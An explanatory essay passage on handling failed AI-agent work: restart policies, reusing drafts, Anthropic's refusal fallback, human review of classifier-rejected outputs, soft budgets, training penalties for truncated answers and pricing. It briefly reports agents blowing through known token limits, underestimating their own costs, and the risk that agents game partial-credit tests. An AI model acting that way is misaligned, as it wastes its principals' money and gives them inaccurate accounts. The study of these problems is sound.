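Srinivasan and colleagues also adapted the FailFast monitor and found that it scored 0.50 within a task at 20,000 tokens. This is compatible with Wang's results, because Wang's monitor can wait until later in a run, when there is more to see, and the replacements got a fresh budget rather than the remainder of the old one. Wang's cold restarts also gained almost nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a replacement that can use the old edits, which is what made restarting worthwhile in Wang's experiment.

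Restarting can pay if someone knows when to do it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the right moment directly. They took 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, rebuilt the state of the files at various steps, and let the agent continue from each one many times. The share of continuations that succeeded gives the value of carrying on from that step. A restart makes sense at step t when

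R(B − t) − V(t) ≥ μ

Here V(t) is the chance of success if the agent carries on from step t, B is the total number of steps allowed, and R(B − t) is the chance that a new attempt succeeds in the steps that remain. The margin μ, set at 0.10, prevents restarts for trivial gains. If an agent has used 20 of its 100 steps, and has a 20% chance of success by carrying on but a 45% chance by starting again with the remaining 80, restarting raises its chance of success by 25 percentage points.

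Restarting at the measured point raised expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Shen and colleagues then made 240 real restarts, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on. Good information about when to restart is therefore valuable, but getting it took a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations to measure each failed run. The 0.57 holds only if the policy never restarts a run that would have succeeded.

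Asking another AI where the agent went wrong uses far fewer resources, but it did not work. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, mark the first mistake in each run. Restarting at the marked step lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08. At about two-thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. The two GPT-6 models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

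Agents often correct their own mistakes, which is partly why a visible mistake is a poor reason to restart. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that browse the web and operate computers, and found that agents recovered from 725 of them without help. For example, an agent may type a city into the wrong field of a travel site, notice two steps later and fix it. Stopping it at the first error would discard a run that was about to recover.

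Any restart with the same agent also has limits. Shen's agent solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Only 21 had between two and six successes, the range in which a new attempt has a good chance of a different result. If a task fails every time, the delegator needs a stronger model, a larger budget or a better task description.

An analyst whose agent has hit its spending limit has to choose between resuming the run and starting a new one. Srinivasan's results support resuming when the limit was tight and the agent had barely begun. They are less informative about a run that has cost many times the expected price, because agents in the most expensive runs often repeat work needlessly.

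### Why edits can help when drafts mislead

One explanation for the conflicting results is that a work product passes on the previous agent's progress but not its faulty reasoning. A new agent that receives only a code change can judge it by running it, without seeing the previous agent's arguments that the change is right, which the old conversation would include.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four DeepSeek models pairs of mathematics problems to test the effect of an answer separately from that of its reasoning. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when they received nothing from the first, 57.2% when they received its answer, and 58.3% when they received both the answer and the reasoning. The reasoning therefore added very little. But the second problem never depended on the first, so it is unclear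 why the answer would help at all. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may account for some or all of the gain.

Two other findings count against the simple form of the explanation. In 35 of Shen's 47 failed runs, the largest fall in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit, usually when it settled on a wrong diagnosis. The edits then implemented that diagnosis, so removing the conversation does not remove the idea. Verma's small models received only a program and a notice that it was wrong, with no reasoning, and they still copied it.

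RestartSmart differs from Verma's experiment in other ways that may matter more. The old edits stay out of the new agent's context until it asks for them. The agent reproduces the fault first, so it has its own evidence of what needs fixing. It can test the edits and remove them with one command. It is also a much larger model. Wang and colleagues compared edits with nothing, but not with a summary or a full trajectory, so their results can't show which of these features produced the gain. None of these experiments compared all four ways of rerouting on the same tasks.

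Cheng and colleagues offer some support for having a new agent plan its own approach before it reads an earlier draft. In one of their remedies, the model wrote a general strategy without the draft, then used it to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps. On graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% with the raw draft to 43.7%, still slightly below the 47.0% it scored with no draft. On one mathematics set, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with this method, compared with 80.4% with no draft and 65.5% with the raw draft. The method takes at least twice as much computation as using the draft directly.

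Checking each piece before passing it on is another way to use failed work, but the checks have to be very good. Liu and colleagues analysed a task of N steps in which an agent may make up to R attempts at each step and keeps the first result that passes a check. If a check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and a result that passes is wrong with probability at most α, then

chance that every kept result is correct ≥ [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

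Suppose the market report has ten sections, a check rejects a fifth of attempts, and 2% of the sections that pass are wrong. With three attempts per section, the formula gives at least a 75% chance that the whole report is correct. Five attempts raise this minimum to 81%, but more attempts can't raise it above 82%, because retries don't correct errors that the check has missed. For a minimum of 95%, at most about 0.5% of the sections that pass can be wrong. These are worst-case figures, since a later step may repair an earlier error, but a long chain of agents still needs stricter checks than a single handover.

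For the market report, the evidence favours giving the second agent the seven sections as files, without the trajectory. The analyst should state in the assignment that the sections come from a stopped run and that nobody has confirmed their facts. The analyst could also ask for an outline of sections 8 to 10 before the agent opens the files, then have it check any figure it reuses against the original source. This advice is extrapolated from evidence on code and mathematics. Tests can expose a bad edit in software, but a plausible false claim about a market may remain until a reader notices it.

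### How Anthropic hands over a refused answer

A policy failure calls for a different kind of retry, because the same model will usually refuse the request again. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how to reroute such requests automatically. Several Claude models run with safety classifiers, programs that can stop a reply before it starts or partway through. The developer then receives a refusal that normally names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. The same documentation advises developers to discard partial output.

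A developer can also ask Anthropic's servers to try another Claude model. She can name up to three, or let Anthropic choose one according to the policy area. Only a safety refusal triggers this fallback, so a request that fails because of a rate limit or server error returns the error. Some refusals have no recommended fallback. For example, if a request is refused because it asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, the developer has to reword it.

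Suppose the second agent is halfway through a section on security software when a classifier mistakes it for help with hacking. What happens to the half-written section depends on how the developer receives replies:

| | Streaming (text arrives as the model writes it) | Non-streaming (the reply arrives all at once) |
|---|---|---|
| The half-written section | Stays in the reply | Left out of the reply |
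| What the fallback model receives | The original request and the partial text | The original request only |
| What it writes | A continuation | A new answer |

In streaming mode, the refused text becomes the start of the finished answer, and a marker shows where one model stopped and the other began. In non-streaming mode, a different model starts the answer from scratch. The modes probably differ because someone reading a reply as it streams has already seen the first part, and replacing it would be confusing.

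The advice to discard partial output concerns replies that end in a refusal, so this contradicts it less than it first seems. Still, the same half-written section is kept when streaming and discarded otherwise, though the delivery mode has no bearing on whether the text is accurate or safe. When streaming, the fallback model continues from text that broke a rule if the classifier was right, while the non-streaming mode throws away sound work if the classifier was wrong.

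The streaming handover comes close to passing on a work product without its reasoning, because the fallback model receives the text of the partial reply but not the first model's thinking or tool calls. When the conversation continues, the developer must keep that text but remove the first model's thinking and any calls to her own tools from before the handover. She keeps calls to tools on Anthropic's servers if they have results. Many fallback models can't read another model's thinking anyway, so this design isn't evidence that leaving out the reasoning improves answers.

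After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the second model for about an hour, which avoids a predictable refusal at every turn. The fallback setting does not cover requests that an agent's tools make to other models, so each subagent needs its own.

A developer can test which handover gives better answers in her application by sending the same requests with streaming on and off, then comparing the replies that needed a fallback. To start every refused request clean, she can turn streaming off, or catch the refusal in her own software and send the original request to another model.

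## Can people judge a rejected output well?

A classifier may mistake a section on security software for hacking advice. Instead of rerouting the request, a company could let a person read the section and release it, but this is worthwhile only if that person can tell false alarms from real failures.

### Why a good check can reject mostly good work

In an illustrative case, a company's agents write 10,000 reports, and 1% of them break the rule on customers' data. The privacy check rejects 95% of these reports and 2% of the compliant ones. A reviewer then reads every rejected report and releases 95% of the compliant ones and 20% of the violations.

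| | Compliant | Violations | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 9,702 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Rejected by the check | 198 | 95 | 32% |
| Rejected, then released by the reviewer | 188 | 19 | 9% |

The check classifies about 98% of the reports correctly, but two thirds of those it rejects are fine. Violations are so rare that the check rejects more compliant reports (198, or 2% of 9,900) than bad ones (95). This is a strong reason to have someone look at the rejected reports rather than delete them all.

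However, about 9% of the reports that the reviewer releases break the rule, compared with 0.05% of those that passed the check. Her review recovers 188 good reports but raises the number of violations that get out from 5 to 24. For her released reports to be as clean as those that passed, she could release only about one in a thousand of the violations she reviews.

The result depends heavily on how common violations are. If 10% of the reports broke the rule, only 16% of the rejected ones would be compliant, and the same reviewer would release 190 violations and 171 compliant reports. A company that doesn't know its violation rate can't tell which situation it is in.

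Budget checks don't raise false alarms in this sense, because an agent that spent $5.60 did exceed a $5 limit. Someone reviewing a report labeled over budget has to judge the work itself, and the label doesn't indicate where the faults might be.

### What people do with faulty AI work

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure or draft a person sees to influence their later judgement. Both could make a reviewer release more than the 20% of violations assumed above.

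*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, and its top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

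These averages understate the effect, because half of the first group's cases had no planted error. If that group matched the second on those cases, it got only about 62% of the cases with errors right. The physicians could ignore the advice, but about 70% of both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without any.

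*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

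Other experts were better at resisting wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgement at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. An analyst who needs her market report by the afternoon reviews it under similar time pressure.

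The task of the reviewer in the example above is closer to reviewing a draft than to reading a scan. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply. Four replies contained errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty replies unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Some physicians therefore edited a reply but left its error in. If the reviewer missed violations as often as these physicians missed errors, about a quarter of the reports she released would break the rule.

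A list of faults can anchor programmers, just as a draft can. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 developers, some started from a code review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the places it pointed to, but did not find a larger number of serious faults than those who worked without it. They reported more minor faults, as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (2026) notes, and saved no time. *Man and machine* (2026) cites experiments in which professional judges were prone to anchoring, although this evidence is about judges in general and not about AI drafts.

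### Which errors people catch

Some studies have found more careful reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their own work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in. The radiologists and physicians above were also experts, but their decisions did not affect real patients.

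In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical AI system. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified such statements, and the combination made fewer errors overall. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed the splint, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This was only one error, and a physician could easily check it against what had happened.

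The type of error may explain much of the difference between these results. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counted as a valid entry.

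Deciding whether a paragraph breaks a privacy policy is more like applying those rules than spotting a wrong digit. A privacy officer should do better than 31%, because she knows her rules better than someone who has just read three screens of instructions knows theirs, but an analyst who reviews the same paragraph may not do better.

Missing material is also hard to spot. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. This matters most for budget failures. An analyst will see that a ten-section report stops at section 7, but could easily overlook a competitor that the agent never added to section 2.

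Someone reviewing quarantined work at least knows that it failed a check, which should make her more careful with a policy failure than the physicians were with their drafts.

### How doctors treat automatic warnings

Hospitals have studied people who override automatic checks for more than twenty years. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list.

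Doctors override most of these warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%. Whether the overrides were right is far less settled. The share of inappropriate ones ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, depending on the study. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found similarly wide ranges for most types of alert:

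| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well people are judging. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covers a hospital where experts examined 382 alerts and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so a larger share of the hospital's alerts as a whole was probably relevant. For those medications, though, a doctor who overrode every alert would nearly always have been right.

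In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, by contrast, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about kidney function, and experts who reviewed a sample of those overrides judged only 29.4% appropriate. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs. To check whether its reviewers release too much, a company should have someone re-examine a sample of each reviewer's releases, because counting releases won't show whether they were appropriate.

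*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns of alarm fatigue, in which overriding becomes a habit and doctors miss the alerts that matter. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed assessed harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. Even so, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of the evidence on patient safety, found that prescribing software with such alerts reduces medication errors overall, so a check can be useful even when people override most of its warnings.

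People are much more likely to heed a strong warning than a weak one. A Chinese hospital sorts its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the orders they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The levels cover different kinds of problem, so the alert's strength may not explain the whole gap. But a privacy rule that appears only as a reminder is unlikely to stop many reports.

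As in hospitals, false alarms probably wear down reviewers' attention to AI output, and each type of check probably needs its own error rate. The hospital override rates don't transfer, because a doctor who overrides an alert is defending her own decision about a patient she knows, whereas a reviewer is judging a machine's work and may know nothing about how the agent produced it. One of doctors' most common reasons for an override is "will monitor", meaning that they will watch the patient and can stop the drug if something goes wrong. Reviewers often lack that safeguard. For example, they can't recall a customer's record after the mailing system has sent it.

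### Adding the cost of a wrong release

The earlier rule for when to inspect a stopped task compared only the time that inspection takes with the time it might save. It can be extended to allow for mistakes:

p(D − R) > I + qL

As before, p is the chance that the output is usable, D the cost of redoing the task, R the cost of repair and I the cost of inspection. The new terms are q, the chance that an inspection ends with someone wrongly accepting a harmful output, and L, the resulting loss, measured in the same units as the costs.

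In the earlier example, the analyst needed 5 minutes to inspect the report, 20 to repair it and 60 to redo it, so the threshold for p was 5/40, or 12.5%. Suppose there is also a 2% chance, q, that she accepts an output that causes a loss equivalent to 1,000 minutes of work, or about 17 hours. The expected harm is 20 minutes, which raises the threshold to 25/40, or 62.5%. If q reached 3.5%, the expected harm would be 35 minutes and no value of p would be high enough.

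In the base-rate example, q is 6.5%, because 19 of the 293 inspections end with the release of a violation. Another 64% end with the release of a compliant report, which saves an average of 26 minutes per inspection, using the analyst's times. Each inspection takes 5 minutes, so the net saving of 21 minutes outweighs the harm only if the harm from a released violation is equivalent to less than about 320 minutes of work. The notifications and legal advice needed after a customer record leaks could easily exceed that on their own.

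When a task fails because it went over budget, the expected harm from releasing its output is often small. If there is a 5% chance that the analyst accepts a wrong figure, and correcting it later takes an hour, the expected harm is 3 minutes, which raises the threshold only from 12.5% to 20%. A reviewer can therefore be good enough to release over-budget work but not work that failed a privacy check.

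The rule treats p and q as separate, but they usually move in opposite directions, because a batch with more sound work contains fewer violations to release by mistake. A company could use the test described earlier, with invented customers' details, to measure how often its reviewers release a violation. Multiplying that rate by the share of violations among the rejected reports gives q.

### Which safeguards improve the judgement

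#### Judging before seeing the AI's opinion

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on a faulty recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer has to read a paragraph to judge it, but she can give her own verdict before she sees the agent's argument that the paragraph is harmless or another model's opinion of it.

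The privacy officer's judgment also depends on what she sees alongside the output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI fact-checker. People relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. For the market report, this favours showing her the paragraph next to the database record it came from, without the agent's reasoning. As people in the study gained practice, though, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of help became harmful.

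Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar weakness. They showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. This mostly led people to adopt right answers and did little to help them catch wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but where they were wrong, the rise of 5.3 points was not statistically significant.

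#### Showing the failed constraint first

A label such as "Section 4 may contain a customer's data" directs the reviewer to the problem. None of these experiments tested such a label, but developers in the code-review experiment looked where the AI's list pointed. A reviewer will therefore probably examine section 4 closely and pay less attention to the late-payment figure in section 6, which came from the same customer. To reduce this risk, the label should list every passage that draws on the flagged record.

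#### Making refusal as easy as release

Some of Beck's participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They corrected fewer errors than participants who only had to mark it, but they also changed fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly differed. For a privacy rule, missing a violation usually does more harm than refusing a good report, so catching fewer errors in exchange for fewer false alarms is a bad trade. A form that releases a report with one click but demands a written reason for refusing it pushes reviewers towards missing violations.

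Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People who were more sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors. A company might therefore ask someone other than the agent's keenest user to review the agent's rejected work.

#### Adding a second reviewer

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The vote combined between five and six ratings per sentence on average, so a single extra reviewer would probably help less.

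Requiring two people to agree before a release could help more. If each reviewer in the base-rate example released 20% of violations and their mistakes were independent, only 4% of violations would get past both. About 2% of the released reports would then break the rule, instead of 9%, but the company would lose about nine more good reports. The second reviewer would need to read only the 207 reports that the first had approved.

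Two reviewers who read the same persuasive draft are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic errors than people who label from scratch. A second reviewer who always made the same mistakes as the first would add nothing. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second removes at least one reason for them to agree.

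The second reviewer could be an AI system. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job* (2026), language models acting as judges adopted a lawyer's planted error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, though they may have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record. They rarely pointed out the error. Telling them they had a duty to check raised the share of explicit corrections from 9% to 25%. A company that uses an AI reviewer should state that duty in the instructions and require the reviewer to name the fault it was asked to look for.

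#### Re-running the check after edits

The physicians in Biro's study sometimes edited a reply without removing its error, and checking the edited version again could catch that kind of mistake. If the reviewer had edited all 19 violations she released, and the check again caught 95%, only about one would get through. The true number would probably be higher, because a careless edit might delete the customer's name, which the check detects, but leave an address that identifies her just as well.

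Re-running the check can't settle a false alarm, because a filter that mistakes a public company for a private customer will probably reject the same text again. A second reviewer is more useful, and any mistake they confirm can help correct the filter. If the company cut its false alarms from 2% to 1%, reviewers would have 194 reports to read instead of 293. About half of the 194 would be real violations, so reviewers would have more reason to read each one carefully.

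## Does accepting over-budget work weaken the budget?

A report whose only fault is going over budget usually passes the inspection rule, but the rule applies to one task at a time. If the analyst accepts every report that exceeds its $5 limit, the limit may stop restraining spending, and next month's reports may cost $8. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first in state-owned firms and later in banks.

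### The soft budget constraint

The economist János Kornai observed that firms in socialist economies knew the state would save them from bankruptcy by covering their losses, so they paid little attention to profit, and inefficient firms multiplied. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations of it were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender who cares only about money can also create a soft budget constraint.

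Suppose a manager proposes a project that will be worth 100 when finished and nothing before then. She asks for 60, although she knows it will cost 130. The funder can't tell her project from one that will cost 60, so he pays. When the 60 runs out, he learns that finishing will cost another 70.

| Funder's choice after spending 60 | Further cost | Value received | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
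| Stop | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Finish | 70 | 100 | −30 |

Finishing is the right choice at that point because it halves the loss, but he would never have agreed to pay 130 for something worth 100. If V is the value of the result, B the budget and C the true cost, he will finish the project whenever V > C − B, but it was worth starting only if V > C. He is trapped whenever

C − B < V < C

which here covers any true cost between 100 and 160.

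The manager proposes the project because she expects a rescue. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, she gains if the project is completed, for instance in reputation, but loses if the lender cuts it short. A credible threat to stop at 60 would have kept her from proposing it. But the threat is hard to make credible, because at that point both sides prefer to finish.

Carrying out the threat is also expensive. When the threat fails to deter a bad project, the funder loses 60 instead of 30. If it deters a share d of bad projects, his average loss per bad project is 60(1 − d), which is less than 30 only if d is more than half.

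Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that splitting the money between lenders can make the threat credible. Suppose each stage of a project costs 1. A bank that can fund both stages will collect the whole return, so it monitors the project closely, and the finished project brings in 1.2. That is more than the 1 still needed, so the bank funds the second stage. If the bank needs an outside lender for that stage, it must share the return with a lender who can't see how well it has monitored. It therefore monitors less, and the expected return might fall to 0.9. Nobody will then fund the second stage, so managers with bad projects stop applying. But this arrangement also deters profitable projects that take a long time to pay off.

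### Who would respond to a stricter budget

Refusing over-budget work deters only someone who can foresee the overrun, wants the project finished and will bear the consequences of a refusal. A single run of an AI agent hardly fits that description. Ye and Tan note that older theories of agents relied on sanctions for those that broke a commitment, but a language-model agent usually exists for one task and then disappears. Their system simply halts an agent that exceeds its budget, attributes the overrun to the orchestrator (the system or person that allotted the budget) and records it for audit.

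Agents often fail to respond even to a limit that the software enforces. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models very large repetitive jobs, such as judging how well 2.6 million products matched shoppers' searches. Each agent had 5 million tokens, could check its remaining budget at any time and knew that the software would end the run at the limit. Even so, 21 of 60 runs hit the limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then launched a script that soon used up the rest.

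*BAGEN* found that agents tended to underestimate their own costs in all 20 combinations of model and task. This tendency can also draw a delegator into repeated rescues. Suppose a result is worth 100, the delegator has spent 60, and the agent reports that it needs another 40. Paying is reasonable if the report is right. But if the agent reports the same thing after each payment, three payments bring the total to 180, even though each one seemed reasonable at the time. The agent's underestimates are unintentional, but they cost the delegator as much as the manager's dishonesty.

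Some of the agents' optimism can be corrected. *BAGEN* found that stopping runs the agent itself had judged impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But the agents usually recognised failure only in the last fifth of the run.

Deterrence is more likely to work on the analyst than on her agent, because she will order another report next month and may know that ten sections normally cost more than $5. The companies that train models and sell agents' work also outlast a single task, so training and pricing can create incentives that one run cannot.

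### How training treats unfinished answers

Developers face a similar choice when they train models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. The software cuts off any attempt that reaches a maximum length, and the developers have to decide how to score the unfinished answer.

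Training methods commonly penalise cut-off attempts by default. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, objects that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. Its developers first excluded cut-off attempts from training (overlong filtering), and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30 to 36. After another change brought it to 38, they added a soft penalty for length, and the score rose to 41. Attempts of up to 16,384 tokens received no length penalty. From there to the hard limit of 20,480, the penalty grew steadily from 0 to 1. A correct answer received 1 before any penalty, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, would receive 0.5.

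Excluding cut-off attempts from training is a little like accepting every overrun without comment, and it can encourage overruns. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of cut-off attempts they excluded while training coding models. The more they excluded, the faster the answers grew and the closer they came to the length limit. Excluding 30% had about the same effect on growth as excluding all of them. Performance rose quickly and then declined, most sharply when they excluded every cut-off attempt. They got the best final results by excluding only a random share of the cut-off attempts, and only those that had not gone wrong or begun repeating themselves. Excluding cut-off attempts is the closest parallel in training to a soft budget, but an imperfect one, because an excluded attempt earns no reward, while a rescued firm gets more money.

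Enforcing a limit strictly teaches a model to exceed it less often. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of answers were cut off at the start of training. Unfinished answers couldn't earn credit, and the model gradually learned to write fewer overlong ones. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave no reward to any answer over the limit and cut average length by more than 70% without losing accuracy. Early in training, though, all 16 attempts at about half the problems earned nothing, often because every one was too long, so the model had no successes to learn from. To fix this, the researchers had to set such problems aside until the model could solve some of them, and also change how the training compared attempts.

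If the limit itself is wrong, changing the penalty may not help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good attempts needed more room than the limit allowed. Excluding them removed most of the data, and learning stalled. Raising the limit solved the problem.

For long agent tasks, some developers now score whatever work exists when time runs out. In *QwenGyre*, an Alibaba system for training agents on tasks that last hours, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that giving every timed-out attempt the same failing score hides how far each one got. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) run a task's tests when the agent finishes or reaches its limit, and reward it for each test that passes. Their earlier attempt to reward only complete success never improved on the starting model. They acknowledge that an agent could learn to collect points without doing the task,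 so they removed tasks with weak tests and monitored whether runs grew longer. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, penalises reaching the limit only if the run fails.

Partial credit of this kind doesn't have to weaken a budget. The agent gets no extra time, and it still gets more credit for finishing. It also has a reason to produce something usable early, which is what a delegator wants from an agent that may be stopped. But an analyst who accepts a $5.60 report doesn't change these incentives unless the model's developer later trains on records of such decisions.

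### Who pays for rejected work

A company that sells an agent's work can respond to how customers pay. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a delegator who can't see which language model the other party uses or how many tokens it spends. It derives the best payment that rises linearly with the quality of the result. The main model assumes checking the result is free, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers but not for a market report.

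Charging by the token leaves most of the risk with the customer. She pays for the seven sections whether or not she uses them, so rejecting the report punishes nobody but her. Anthropic applies the same principle to most refusals by its safety classifiers, with an exception for some that come before the model has written anything:

| When the refusal comes | What the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Before any output, over biology, help with competing AI models, or extraction of the model's reasoning | The normal rate for the request |
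| Before any output, over cybersecurity or any other area | Nothing |
| Partway through the output | The normal rate for the request and the text written so far |

Anthropic charges for some early refusals to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale. It limits the charge to areas where it had measured few false alarms as of September 2026. This limit is sensible, because customers shouldn't have to pay when Anthropic refuses a legitimate request by mistake.

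This protection doesn't cover refusals partway through a reply. The customer pays for the partial text even if the classifier was wrong, and Anthropic advises her to discard it. If she has set up a fallback model and isn't streaming the reply, she pays for both models' output but never receives the refused part. Anthropic has still paid to produce that part. If partial text were free, someone reading a streamed reply could get most of an answer for nothing by provoking a refusal near the end.

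Some vendors charge for results instead. In 2023, Intercom, which sells customer-service software, began charging 99 cents for each customer query that its AI agent resolved. Under this pricing, the vendor pays for failed attempts, so it has a reason to control its token use, but it also has a reason to define success generously. Intercom could count a query as resolved when the customer left without asking for more help.

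Paying by result creates a new problem if the buyer can declare the work a failure, pay nothing and use it anyway.

### Rejecting work and keeping it

Under American sales law, a buyer who rejects goods and then treats them as her own wrongs the seller. This rule is in section 2-602 of the Uniform Commercial Code, whose sales rules nearly every state has adopted. The Code would not normally govern an AI service, but it offers a carefully developed comparison. Under section 2-601, if a delivery departs from the contract, the buyer may generally reject all of it, accept all of it, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. A commercial unit is something the trade treats as a single whole, such as a machine or a suite of furniture. Section 2-602 also requires the buyer to reject within a reasonable time and notify the seller.

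Suppose the analyst buys a ten-section report from a vendor for $50 and finds only six sections usable. By analogy, she could keep the six, pay $30 and reject the other four, but she could not reject the whole report and still send six sections to the sales director. If the sections made sense only together, the report would be one unit, and she would have to accept or reject all of it.

The law also lets a buyer keep faulty goods and still claim for the defect, deducting her loss from the price, if she notifies the seller within a reasonable time. But if she repeatedly accepts late deliveries without objecting, a court may treat the deadline as waived, so her silence can weaken the contract much as repeated rescues weaken a budget.

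By contrast, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, let requesters reject a worker's submission, pay nothing and still keep it. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, who built a website where workers could review requesters, criticised these terms in 2013. A dishonest requester could save money by rejecting good work. Rejections also lowered a worker's approval rating, which other requesters used to decide who could do their tasks. Requesters had a legitimate difficulty too, since some workers submitted careless answers and nobody can judge an answer without seeing it.

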